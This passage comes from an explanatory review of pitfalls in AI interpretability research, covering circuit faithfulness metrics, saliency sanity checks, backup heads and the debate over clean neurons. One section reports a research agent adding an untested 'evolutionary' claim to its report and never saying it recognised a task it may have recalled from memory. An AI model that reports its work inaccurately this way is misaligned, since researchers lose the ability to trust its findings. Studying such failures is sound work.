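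Noise may produce different results than a swap because it disrupts more than the fact being tested. In normal sentences about John and Mary, the heads that copy the right name give it 58 percent of their attention on average. After the researchers added noise, these heads gave 26 percent to one name and 21 percent to the other. Restoring the signal that normally guides them recovered the whole logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise.

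Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that findings made with noise are illusory. Swapping produced the sharper peak for some arithmetic tasks. They recommend swapping where possible because the model then processes an ordinary sentence.

The choice of which word to change also affects the result. In most versions of the experiment, changing the second mention of "John" failed to identify at least two of the three heads that copy the name, whereas changing the two names at the start of the sentence identified all three in almost every version. Both choices are valid because each traces different information through the network, but a researcher who tried only the first could conclude that these heads hardly matter.

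### How researchers remove the rest of the network

Researchers test a proposed circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything else and measuring how much of the full model's logit difference remains. Kevin Wang and colleagues reported 87 percent for the John and Mary circuit in GPT-2 Small. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that the same circuit scored above 100 percent or below zero under other reasonable versions of the test.

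They list six choices made in computing such a score, including what replaces the ablated activations and whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made the same choices. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis ablated connections at specific token positions, and its median score was well over 100 percent. This means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, which suggests that it left out components that normally weaken that preference.

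The score also depends on whether researchers average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both. Averaging the logit differences first gives (2 + 2) / (4 + 1), or 80 percent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50 and 200 percent, which average 125 percent. In the real data, a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues also found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

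Some of this disagreement arises because the tests measure different things about the circuit. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. Its algorithm was written by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. One connection carries only the position of each character. Setting its activation to zero destroys that information, so the connection seems essential. But the positions are the same in every input, so replacing the activation with one from another input changes nothing, and the connection seems irrelevant.

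An earlier study had included this connection in its answer key, the circuit it treated as correct. The connection belongs there if one ablates by setting activations to zero, but the three automatic methods the study tested replace activations with those from other inputs, and all three seemed to make mistakes. Their low scores came largely from this mismatch between the methods and the answer key. Miller and colleagues showed that each method could recover the circuit perfectly once the answer key used the same kind of ablation as the methods and the methods worked on connections.

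Finally, a circuit depends on which prompts the researcher samples. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a component's importance as an average over all relevant prompts, which researchers can only estimate, and points out that they seldom report the uncertainty. Suppose a component's true average effect is 0.10, the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the circuit includes every component with an estimated effect above 0.09. With 100 prompts, the estimate has a standard error of 0.02, so the component would be left out in about three samples out of ten. Testing more prompts would make this less likely, but it would not help the researcher choose between ablating with zeros and ablating with activations from another input.

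## How do researchers' own judgements turn weak evidence into a finding?

Researchers still have to decide what a score means, and they often judge pictures without any score. When a saliency map marks the bird in a photograph, they may wrongly conclude that the network recognized the bird by those pixels. Even if the map was calculated correctly, it is weak evidence for that conclusion, because procedures that don't involve the network can mark the bird too.

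### Saliency maps that look right

An edge detector marks the places where an image changes sharply, and needs no network or training data. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that its output looked strikingly similar to the maps from some popular saliency methods. They then ran two tests to see which methods depend on what a network has learned.

In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working down until no learned weights remained. For Inception v3, an image classifier, this took 17 steps. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels right. Such a network has to memorize its training images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. A map that explains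 what a network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

| Method | How it works | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel | Map changes | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the last convolutional layer | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Calculates gradients but sets negative ones to zero at each ReLU | No change | Some change, but the map still looks plausible |
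| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |

Adebayo and colleagues trace the resemblance to edge detection to convolution, in which a network applies the same small filter all over an image. A row of six pixels with brightness 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 is enough to show how this works. Suppose an untrained network applies an arbitrary filter to each pair of neighbours and adds up the results:

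ReLU(right − 2 × left)

This gives ReLU(1 − 2) = 0 within the dark pixels and ReLU(5 − 10) = 0 within the bright ones. Only the pair at the boundary produces a positive number, ReLU(5 − 2) = 3. The gradient is therefore −2 for the third pixel, +1 for the fourth and zero everywhere else, so the map marks the edge even though the network has learned nothing.

Integrated gradients keep the object visible whatever the gradients are. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels match the blank black image used for comparison, so they always get a value of zero and the digit's shape still shows.

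Edges often coincide with the object that a person expects the network to use. Adebayo and colleagues warn that viewers therefore risk confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes.

### Criticism of the sanity checks

The tests also depend on human choices. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the developers of integrated gradients, replied to an earlier workshop version of the study. They found that its results for their method came from ignoring the signs of the values and comparing black pixels, which make up about 80 percent of a typical digit image. In a simulation, two lists of random positive numbers had a rank correlation above 0.8 when half the entries in each were zero, in the same positions. Without the black pixels, the correlation between maps from the trained and randomized networks fell to about 0.4, roughly what two random maps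 multiplied by the same image would give. With the signs restored, it fell to zero.

In their full paper, Adebayo and colleagues report results with and without signs, and agree that the signed correlation disappears. The values therefore depend on the network. But many maps show only the size of each value, so a person looking at one could still mistake a random network for a trained one.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of images. When a digit is the only thing in a picture, a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, but a map for a random network may reasonably highlight it too. They therefore built tasks in which the two maps should differ. One used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed,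 since their maps marked only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one.

A method can also pass a randomization test for a bad reason. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that maps of random noise get close to the best possible score on a common measure of image similarity, because two unrelated noise patterns hardly resemble each other. They also covered parts of images with blurred patches to see which regions affected the network's output. Guided backpropagation predicted these effects much better than plain gradients did, although it had done worse on the randomization test.

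They argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same while the lower layers remain intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can respond to it either, whether its weights are trained or random. This argument does not cover the last stage of the test, when every layer is random. Guided backpropagation still showed no change at that stage. Yona and Greenfeld's explanation could apply here, because the photographs in the original study mostly show one central object.

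Researchers still use the tests, but more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out the similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticized, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats randomization as a complementary diagnostic. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient. Yona and Greenfeld's results imply that passing is necessary only on images for which the trained and random networks should produce different maps, since a method can fail by correctly producing similar ones.

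### Attention maps and lists of properties

Attention maps, which show how much weight an attention head gives to each word in a sentence, are easy to read in the same way. If a head at "Labradoodle" gives most of its weight to "dog", a researcher may conclude that the head represents the relation between a breed and its species. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) set out to study such relations with established methods, but ended up analysing why the methods failed.

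The researchers shuffled the vectors for the words, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions. The resulting attention maps still appeared linguistically structured. If a map looks just as meaningful after its sentence is scrambled, its appearance is weak evidence that the attention head represents a relation between words. The paper gives no figures for this result, so readers can't tell how structured the altered maps were or who judged them.

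Abdelhalim and colleagues also argue that in later layers, the vector at a position no longer corresponds to the word there, because it becomes much less similar to the word's original vector. That is a good reason not to read a later layer's attention map as a diagram of links between words. But a vector can change a great deal and still identify the word, so the drop in similarity does not show that the vector has lost the word's identity.

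Their second method, property inference, uses a model's vector for a word to predict properties that people have listed for that word, such as what an object is made of. Researchers often take good predictions as evidence that the model has learned these properties. The team tested this on BERT's input vectors, with real properties and with two kinds of meaningless replacement. The table shows results for two datasets. The first score compares the ten highest-ranked properties with the listed ones, and the second is a rank correlation.

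| What the method had to predict | Listed properties (541 words) | Numerical ratings (535 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Real properties | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Shuffled properties | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Random numbers | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Upper bound for real properties | 0.27 | 0.90 |

Predicting the properties from themselves gives the upper bound, which is why a score of 0.25 is better than it sounds. The scores for shuffled properties are about 40 percent as high as those for the real properties, although the paper describes them as nearly the same. The results show that a researcher needs the shuffled baseline to interpret the score, not that the score is independent of meaning.

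In another test, the team replaced only the categories that words belong to, so that a dog might no longer count as an animal. The score on the first dataset fell from 0.25 to 0.23, and the team concluded that the method is insensitive to meaning. But they had left all the other properties intact, and correct predictions of those could have kept the score high. Scoring the replaced categories separately would help decide between these explanations.

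### How a few examples become a finding

**Seeing a pattern.** The annotators in the BERT study sometimes saw patterns even in random sentences. Simple probability explains why this is easy to do. Suppose a property such as "mentions a family member" applies to one sentence in ten. The chance that at least three of ten random sentences share it, which was enough to count as a pattern in that study, is about 7 percent. If a reader could notice any of 20 such properties, and they occur independently, the chance that at least one of them reaches three sentences is

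1 − 0.93²⁰ ≈ 0.77

The reader is right that three of the sentences mention a family member. The mistake is to treat that property as if somebody had predicted it before reading the sentences.

**Choosing examples that fit.** If 12 of the 40 passages that activate a neuron are about France, a researcher can print six of those 12 and make the neuron look perfectly consistent. Readers cannot detect this from the paper alone because it omits the 28 passages about other subjects. The best-documented selection of this kind is in the choice of methods. Adebayo and colleagues write that visual appeal often guided the development of saliency methods. Guided backpropagation produces more attractive maps than plain gradients, but Yona and Greenfeld point out that this does not make them better explanations. If researchers prefer methods that produce convincing pictures, the field will accumulate such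 pictures even if nobody hides a bad one.

**Trusting a name.** Circuit researchers give attention heads names such as "previous-token head", for a head that attends to the token just before the current one. Later researchers may use these names as correct answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found a doubtful case while testing an automated system on the task with John and Mary. An earlier study had called head 2.6 in the language model Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the system's experiments did not consistently show that behaviour. The team then ran the head on 150 examples of general text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases.

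Haklay and colleagues say that this result raises the question of whether the head should have that name. Some accounts go further and say that the expert label was wrong. The name does describe a real tendency, since a head that attended at random in a passage of 100 tokens would favour the previous token only about 1 percent of the time. But it misleads anyone who takes it as a full description, because the head does something else more than half the time.

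They also examined 40 heads in LLaMA-7B that an earlier study had named "value fetchers". In a prompt that lists which object is in which box, these heads are supposed to retrieve the object from the box in question. The team used 500 prompts to test whether each head attended to the right object, whether its output favoured a wrong one, and whether replacing its activation made the right answer more likely. Some of the heads did not behave as the name implies. Four of the researchers had also worked on the earlier study.

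A name can also make an explanation seem deeper than it is. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. The name "value fetcher" describes what an attention head does, but a researcher who knows the name may still not know how the head finds the value.

**Researchers may stop at the first explanation that fits.** This habit is hard to identify in a particular study because published papers seldom record which alternatives a team considered or why it stopped looking. Sharkey and colleagues' complaint that hypotheses are treated as conclusions suggests that it is common. The category test in *LLMs Explain't* is a possible example, since the paper's conclusion fits the small drop in the score but the intact properties could explain the drop equally well. Simple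 explanations may be especially tempting. *The Flatland Fallacy*, an article about psychology research, argues that simplistic explanations can make people feel that they truly understand something complex.

### Feeling that one understands

Psychologists have studied this feeling directly. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported what they called the illusion of explanatory depth, people's belief that they can explain how something works in more detail than they really can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

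1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

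Across several versions of the experiment, participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have since found this illusion of understanding in experts as well as novices. Interpretability claims are about mechanisms, where a feeling of understanding is least reliable.

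Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for a similar effect with explanations of AI systems. They studied 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 online workers, none chosen for technical expertise. Participants tried to work out how a model behaved in general from a spreadsheet-like display of each input's Shapley value, which is its share of the credit for the model's output. Their sense of understanding fell when the researchers examined it.

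A more recent experiment, reported by Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) in *Perceived System Predictability*, compared how predictable a program felt with how well people could predict it. The 200 participants predicted the behaviour of a program that classifies the sentiment of texts. Adding explanations changed how predictable the program felt, but not how well people predicted it. Making the program more random worsened their predictions, but the program felt no less predictable. Still, people who found the program more predictable also tended to predict it better.

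None of these experiments studied working interpretability researchers, who have more training than online workers and can run further tests. But the results suggest a simple precaution. A researcher who feels they understand a neuron can write down its predicted activations on new inputs and then check them. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends two versions of this for science in general, preregistration (recording predictions before seeing the data) and formal models. Bachmann, van Maanen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't forget the world outside the lab*, add that researchers overestimate how far their results extend beyond carefully arranged conditions. The 42 percent figure for head 2.6 came from this kind of check, on ordinary text instead of sentences built from a template.

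### When language models write the explanations

Automation could remove some of these biases, since a language model can read thousands of passages without getting tired. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that it can also create new ones. Their article is a perspective and not an experiment. *AI as a catalyst for transforming scientific research* reproduces their summary of three illusions:

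- Scientists who use AI to model something may overestimate how well they understand it themselves.
- They may believe that they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test.
- They may treat the tools as having no point of view, although the tools reflect their training data and developers.

In Haklay and colleagues' system, a research agent based on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, designed experiments on one component at a time, revised its hypotheses and wrote a description. GPT-5 then judged which of the experts' published descriptions each of the agent's descriptions matched. The agent averaged 4.5 rounds of experiments per component. Its descriptions agreed with the experts' fairly often, but not consistently more often than those of a simpler system that read one fixed set of results and could not run further tests.

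This comparison cannot show whether the extra experiments were worthwhile, because it scores agents by their agreement with published descriptions. An agent could lose marks for correctly reporting that head 2.6 often ignores the previous token, while one that repeated the published name without testing it would get full marks.

When the researchers asked Claude to describe the John and Mary circuit without running any experiments, it listed the individual heads and their roles from memory. During the analyses themselves, it never said that it recognized the task, and most of its descriptions used different terms from the original paper. For the task with objects in boxes, it did not recall the published circuit but guessed a similar algorithm. Anyone who read only the finished descriptions would have had trouble telling whether Claude had discovered the mechanism, remembered it or guessed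 it.

To find out how much the system relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones:

(1 − α) × original result + α × scrambled result

If Claude had been reproducing the circuit from memory, adding noise should have made little difference. Performance fell substantially once the noise level α exceeded 0.7, so memory alone does not explain the results. Below 0.7, performance hardly changed, either because Claude was relying on memory or because the original pattern was still visible through the noise. Newer models may be better at designing experiments, but they have probably also been trained on more published circuits.

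A fluent description can also contain claims that no experiment supports. In its final report on an attention head that copies the right name, the agent listed attention weights and the effects of patching. It then added a claim that none of the experiments in the report could have tested, that the head's specialization "makes evolutionary sense" because human social interactions follow predictable patterns.

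Haklay and colleagues propose a way to check groups of heads without expert descriptions. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They measured the effect of every swap and scored each grouping from −1 to 1. A grouping scores higher when heads are more interchangeable with members of their own group than with outsiders. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small, the experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. The experts' groups scored higher than random ones on all five tasks tested, though on one task they scored only 0.02. The experts had therefore found real similarities between heads, even where the names they gave those heads are doubtful. The swaps test only which heads belong together, so finding a misnamed head still requires an experiment on what it does.

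## When does the evidence hide a structure that is there?

Interpretability evidence can also miss structure that is there. Ablating a component may have little effect because backup components take over its function. A neuron that seems to respond to unrelated inputs may have a single function that nobody has recognized.

### Why removing a working part can change nothing

An output is overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause, so it would still occur without any one of them. Suppose a model answers "Paris" whenever its score for "Paris" is above 2, and two paths, A and B, can raise that score. In the first version of this model, each path always adds 4. In the second, A adds 4 and B is a backup:

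B = ReLU(4 − A)

| Path removed | Score with two active paths | Score with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| A | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Removing either path leaves the answer unchanged, whether both paths are active or B is only a backup for A. If both are active, a researcher can still see the score fall from 8 to 4. If B is a backup, removing A doesn't change the score either, because B's contribution rises from 0 to 4.

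The researcher can still find A's contribution by removing A while holding B at its original value of 0. The score then falls from 4 to 0, so A has a direct effect of 4. Its total effect, with B free to react, is 0, and the difference is B's compensation. But A and B are never both zero in a normal run of this model, so the experiment has to create an abnormal state to measure A's contribution.

Kevin Wang and colleagues came across backups in GPT-2 Small while studying the sentences about John and Mary. When they removed all the heads that copy the right name, the logit difference fell by only about 5 percent, because other heads started copying the name instead.

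Whole layers can compensate too. When McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated one attention layer of a language model in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), another layer made up for the loss. They were surprised to find this even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Dropout would be an obvious reason for a network to develop backups, but compensation must have some other cause as well.

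They also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the model's most likely next token, which could make an earlier component look less important than it is. Suppose the earlier layers give "Paris" a score of 6 and a late MLP layer subtracts a third of whatever score it receives, leaving 4. If an earlier component that contributed 3 is removed, the late layer receives 3 and subtracts only 1, leaving 2. The final score falls by 2, even though the component contributed 3.

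McGrath and colleagues found that ablating a layer typically affects only a few later layers, which makes compensation easier to trace. A researcher who removes a head and sees no change can reasonably conclude that the model doesn't need the head, but not that the head does nothing when it is present.

Factual recall seems to involve several paths of this kind. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Someone who switched them off one at a time could easily conclude that none of them mattered.

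A similar mistake is possible with unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Developers often judge it by whether the model starts to fail questions on the subject. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) examined models trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so the wrong answers were poor evidence that it was gone.

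### The case that neurons were never tangled

Researchers turned to dictionary learning largely because single neurons looked uninterpretable. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) stated the standard view that the neuron is the most natural unit of computation in a network, but not a natural unit for human understanding. In that study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of a possible 14 for interpretability.

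In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence, some of which he had helped produce. He presents the essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis.

A well-known neuron in the image classifier Inception-V1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers thought it showed that networks put unrelated concepts into one neuron when they have too few neurons to give each concept its own. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. If so, the neuron detects a single feature, and researchers had described its inputs by the objects in them instead of by their shape.

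This reading is plausible for an image network, but almost any two pictures share some shape that is easy to find after the fact. Researchers could test it by measuring the neuron's response to V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars, and to cats and cars photographed so that no V is visible.

Cammarata also withdraws his own reading of a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons in the next layer. They thought the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, which later neurons would read. Cammarata now says that nothing reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the right kind. But the finding that no neuron reads the combination is a negative one, and a search can miss a neuron that does, just as an ablation can miss a working head.

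His third piece of evidence is Inception-V1's last layer, where he and his colleagues had originally found almost no interpretable neurons. He retrained the network with architectural changes that other researchers had devised to help deep layers learn. Its size and training data stayed the same, but 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, so a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, but they did not mix unrelated concepts, which the superposition hypothesis would suggest they should.

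Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. The audits count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and he calls each a pole.

| Share of poles | What the audits found |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He attributes the change since then to better tools and newer models. One neuron in the recent work responds to the *Titanic*, and an automatic tool reported that it also had unrelated jobs. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

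Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which the range of inputs a neuron responds to grows in small steps during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The first and last look unrelated to anyone who hasn't seen the middle step.

Of the five sources of error, Cammarata mainly blames human inference. In the circuit with the dog neurons, he disputes the conclusion that he and Olah drew from the connections. The error in the *Titanic* case comes partly from the inputs, since it disappears when the tool has access to the next word. He also objects to sparse autoencoders, but as an unnecessary remedy rather than the cause of the original mistake.

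The last layer of Inception-V1 doesn't fit any of the five. Changing the architecture produces a different network, so the new network's success can't show that researchers misjudged the old one, only that they were wrong if they took it as typical. Cammarata has separate evidence about the old design, which he retrained while following the least legible neurons he could find. They turned out to be growing into neighbouring concepts.

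### Looking at what a neuron adds

In November, Shone and Dunlap approached the question from the other end, by studying what neurons contribute to the output. An MLP layer's output is a sum with one term for each neuron:

MLP(h′) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + b₂

Here aᵢ is a neuron's activation and wᵢ is its column of the matrix W₂. A neuron can only add a multiple of wᵢ, whatever activates it. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in prompts about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but the answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automatic description of the inputs that activate it does not include the name.

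Shone and Dunlap tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers. They report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

Every neuron adds multiples of one vector by design, and would also do so in a network with random weights. The evidence that neurons are orderly is that Shone and Dunlap can read their vectors as concepts, using a tool called the J-lens. The 1 percent figure also covers only single occasions, so it does not rule out a neuron that serves different purposes on different occasions.

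The John neuron is an example of how a neuron's inputs can vary while its output stays the same. The BERT illusion has been cited as one reason researchers gave up on neurons, but the BERT study examined a layer's output vector, not MLP neurons, so its result can stand even if MLP neurons are easy to read. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects networks to compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, where there is much more need for it, but not in MLP neurons. One of her reasons is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

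### Could the new evidence mislead too?

*Media Monitor* also summarizes the reactions that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant update. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

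The complaint about a hunch is weaker now than it was in October, because Goodfire has since published measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. When they ablated the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations, the model's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 percent. They also found that most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, though they grant that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

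There are two reasons to be careful with this study's ablation result. Later layers might make up for some of what the weak activations did, which is the kind of compensation described in the hydra effect paper. The average rise in loss could also come mostly from a small share of tokens.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that these sparsity figures come from one model, and that the ablation spared an expert that is active on every token. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. The same post reports a test of 23 open models, which asked how many neurons each needs per token to stay within the 2.9 percent limit. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This doesn't contradict the claim that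 each neuron has one job. It does support Hilton's point about scale, since nobody can follow 286,000 neurons for a single word, however clear each of them is.

Automatic scoring can make a neuron's description look more accurate than it is. Tigges and colleagues found that a language model given a neuron's description could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text. "Boats" would be too broad a description of a *Titanic* neuron but would still pass this test, because random passages seldom mention boats. In a test that is harder to pass by accident, they ablated a neuron and replaced it with activations simulated from its description, which repaired 73 percent of the damage that any simulation could have repaired. This result applies only when the neuron is strongly active, and Tigges and colleagues report that descriptions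 become less precise as activations get weaker.

Cammarata's 90 percent figure is more open to doubt because it depends on what counts as one job. He acknowledges this, and warns that the figure changes with how many weak activations the auditor includes. Recursive generalization makes the problem worse. If "iy" and "do it yourself" can count as one job because a chain of small steps connects them, an auditor who looks hard enough could probably connect many unrelated pairs the same way. Watching the neuron develop during training, as Cammarata did in some cases, is a much better check than looking for a connection afterwards.

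The choice of text also matters. In the forum reply *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which prompts and documents Goodfire had used and suggested several kinds that might give different results, including gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Interpretability is supposed to help with surprising behaviour, so it is not enough for a neuron to be easy to read on ordinary text.

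Some of the support for neurons does not depend on descriptions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found in January 2026 that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, and used them to trace circuits. In Shone and Dunlap's practical tests, neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons can therefore be useful even if they are not the best tool for every task and fewer than 90 percent of them have one job. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90 percent figure next with a labelling study. The study would be most informative if the labellers also labelled random directions without knowing which were which, because neurons and random directions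 looked equally coherent in BERT.

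## Which errors recur across methods, and do they share a cause?

The same few errors recur across methods that look very different. The table sorts published cases by method and by source of error. Patching here includes ablation, and visualization includes saliency maps and lists of the inputs that most activate a neuron.

| Source | Probing | Patching | Dictionary learning | Visualization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
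| Inputs | Vaddi and Vaddi: neurons that predicted hallucinations in one domain did little better than guessing in others | *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*: an average effect came from sentences with one order of names | Tian and colleagues: 82 well-rated features were active on at most half of new passages similar to their examples | Bolukbasi and colleagues: a neuron seemed to respond to song titles in one corpus and dated events in another |
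| Intervention | Elazar and colleagues: removing grammatical relations cost 87 points of accuracy, but removing random directions cost almost 82 | Makelov and colleagues: a patch worked through a route the model does not normally use | No clear case | No clear case |
| Fitted surrogate model | Hewitt and Liang: a large probe got 92.8 percent of random labels right | Sutter and colleagues: non-linear maps matched an algorithm to random networks | Chanin and colleagues: a "starts with S" feature missed "short" | No clear case |
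| Metric | *Probing via Prompting*: one probe looked like the least selective, although other tests suggested the opposite | Miller and colleagues: one circuit scored 87 percent, over 100 percent or below zero, depending on the version of the test | Heap and colleagues: automatic scores overlapped for trained and random networks | Binder and colleagues: maps of random noise came close to the best score on a randomization test |
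| Human inference | Ravichander and colleagues: probes decoded tense from networks that had no use for it | Makelov and colleagues: a successful edit did not show that the edited layer stored the fact | *From Input to Output*: for 70.7 percent of features, the text that activated them differed in meaning from the text they promoted | Adebayo and colleagues: an edge detector's output resembled saliency maps |

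Visualization rarely involves changing activations or fitting a second model, which explains two of the gaps. The closest case is a two-dimensional plot of a network's activations that omits a feature the network has learned. In dictionary learning, Grant and colleagues found that swapping a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions into a model produces abnormal activations, but abnormal activations are not in themselves a false finding. A gap may also exist only because nobody has looked for the error.

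### Patterns that cross methods

Some results from probes, alignment maps, dictionary features and saliency maps survive when researchers replace a network's weights with random numbers. Random layers preserve most of the information in the input, and a fitted model or a human viewer can supply whatever else is needed to produce the result.

Other results mostly disappear in untrained models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches a transformer's raw dimensions for readable features and repeats the search on untrained copies of three models. Two of the copies yielded none of the 175 features tested, and the third yielded 11. Circuits also do better than random ones on at least one measure, the consistency of the claims based on them. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, claims based on circuits of the same size disagreed in 27 percent of pairs, compared with 42 percent for random circuits.

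A second recurring error comes from tools that link two unrelated directions. In several methods, one vector determines what the tool responds to and another determines what it changes. A fact edit has both vectors, and so does a sparse autoencoder feature, with the first in its encoder and the second in its decoder. The network itself may not connect the two. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small combined a disconnected direction with a dormant one, and the carry-one feature in *Parasite Features* combined a direction that separates sums with another that changes the answer. Chanin's shuffled decoder showed that standard scores can miss such a mismatch in a dictionary. A neuron also has separate input and output weights, but the network itself links them.

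Researchers also state local results as general ones. The BERT neurons are the classic example, and a similar problem occurs with circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined circuits in five language models. Circuits made of large components, mostly MLP layers, contained much the same parts from one example to the next. But removing one task's circuit damaged an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own circuit. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their task but varied from example to example. Calling either kind "the circuit for this task" therefore overstates the result.

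Finally, researchers sometimes wrongly assume that a network uses any information a probe can decode from it. The opposite mistake is to conclude that a component has no role because removing it has no effect. For example, a backup head can compensate for the head that researchers removed, hiding that head's contribution.

### The dead salmon and its statistical test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, argues that these failures share a cause. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which researchers asked a dead salmon to judge people's emotions from photographs. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations, but it tested many small volumes of the brain separately without correcting for the number of tests.

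In the paper's own salmon, the random BERT and its film reviews, such a correction removes the chance correlations but not the probe's success. The paper therefore separates four kinds of failure:

- **Estimation error.** The result varies with the sample, the random seed or the settings, or researchers ran many tests without a correction.
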